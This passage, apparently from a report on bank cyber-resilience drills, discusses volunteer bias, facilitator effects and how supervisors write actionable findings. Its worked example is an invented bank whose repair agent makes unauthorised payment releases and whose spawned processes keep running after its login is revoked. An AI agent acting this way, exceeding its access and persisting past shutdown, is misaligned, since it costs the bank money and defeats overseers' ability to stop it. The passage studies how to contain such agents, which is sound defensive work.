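A drill can have consequences for a bank even without a formal pass mark. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer quote the PRA's chief executive as saying that cyber and operational resilience will carry materially greater weight in its supervision. A&O Shearman say the regulators propose to use the Cyber Assessment Framework as a key benchmark. A bank may reasonably suspect that its supervisor will remember a bad exploratory drill when applying that benchmark.

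### What a supervisor can't infer

The bias from relying on volunteers can be large. Suppose half of 40 banks can stop an agent reliably. If 80 per cent of these strong banks and 30 per cent of the weak ones volunteer, 16 strong banks and 6 weak ones will take part. The supervisor will find that 73 per cent of participants can stop an agent reliably, when the figure for the sector is 50 per cent. Adding more volunteers of the same kind won't correct this. The supervisor would have to find out how the banks that declined differ, perhaps by giving them a short technical test.

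A good result in one scenario may not predict much about the next. A bank that stops a payment agent quickly has shown that its payments staff can read a release report, but its trading desk uses other tools and works with different people. Some exercises don't even give every participant the same scenario. SIFMA's *Inside Quantum Dawn VIII* describes a flexible format that let firms choose where to go into depth. Members liked this format, but it makes their results hard to compare.

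Advance notice also limits what the results show, because participants in SIMEX 2018 knew about the exercise and had prepared for months. The group that produced a joint statement in under an hour was ready and fully staffed, and it might need much longer on a Sunday night in August. Supervisors can still treat such a result as a best case, since a task that takes two hours with notice is unlikely to take less without it.

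Differences between facilitators can look like differences between banks. Suppose one facilitator runs the invented bank's scenario at three banks, which contain the agent after 50, 60 and 70 minutes. Another runs it at three more, which take 75, 85 and 95 minutes. The second group takes 25 minutes longer on average, but the supervisor can't tell whether those banks are slower to respond or the first facilitator gave more hints. If each bank supplied two comparable teams, and each facilitator ran the drill for one of them, the supervisor could compare the facilitators within the same bank.

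Collecting feedback in more ways doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. Public Safety Canada's *Cyber-Physical Capstone Exercise After-Action Report* drew on live polls, chat messages, emails, a questionnaire and a discussion afterwards, with contributions from players, evaluators and controllers. These sources give a fuller picture than a poll alone, but if a confident facilitator told everyone that the response went well, players might repeat that opinion in all five.

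### A finding that a supervisor can act on

A useful finding identifies a specific fault, the evidence for it and a test that would show whether the bank has fixed it. "Improve coordination between payments and engineering" is a typical finding but nearly useless, because nobody can tell when the bank has done it. The table gives an example of a useful finding from the invented bank's drill.

| Field | The invented bank's entry |
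| --- | --- |
| Finding | Revoking the repair agent's login doesn't stop processes that the agent has created in the payment system |
| Evidence | The access log shows that the login stopped working at 09:47. The payment system's log shows another 224 unauthorised releases by 10:15 |
| Consequence | The bank wrongly released another £1.12 million after the engineer had reported the agent off |
| Cause | Each new process has its own access, and the bank's procedure for stopping the agent doesn't mention such processes |
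| Confidence | High for the fault, because engineers have reproduced it on a copy of the system. Low for the 28 minutes staff took to deal with it, because only one team has tried |
| Interim limit | The head of payments bars the agent from creating processes, starting today |
| Repair | Within eight weeks, the head of payment technology provides one command that stops the agent and everything it has created |
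| Retest | An engineer who didn't build the command starts three processes in a copy of the system. All three must stop within two minutes |
| Other firms | The supervisor may describe the fault, without naming the bank, to firms whose agents can create processes |

The evidence should come from the original logs, because mistakes in early accounts can persist. A&O Shearman notes that firms now use AI tools to speed up investigations, and warns that errors in the tools' output can end up in regulatory reports. If the finding repeated the incomplete payment count from the invented bank's first report, the supervisor might never learn that a second process existed.

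The confidence entry also helps the supervisor decide how to use each part of the finding. The fault doesn't depend on who took part in the drill, so the supervisor can immediately ask other banks whether their agents can create processes that keep running after a login is revoked. The supervisor shouldn't tell them that finding such a process takes 28 minutes, since another team might need five minutes or two hours.

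After eight weeks, the supervisor can ask for the retest log without asking the bank to repeat the whole drill. If any of the three processes is still running after two minutes, the interim limit stays in place.
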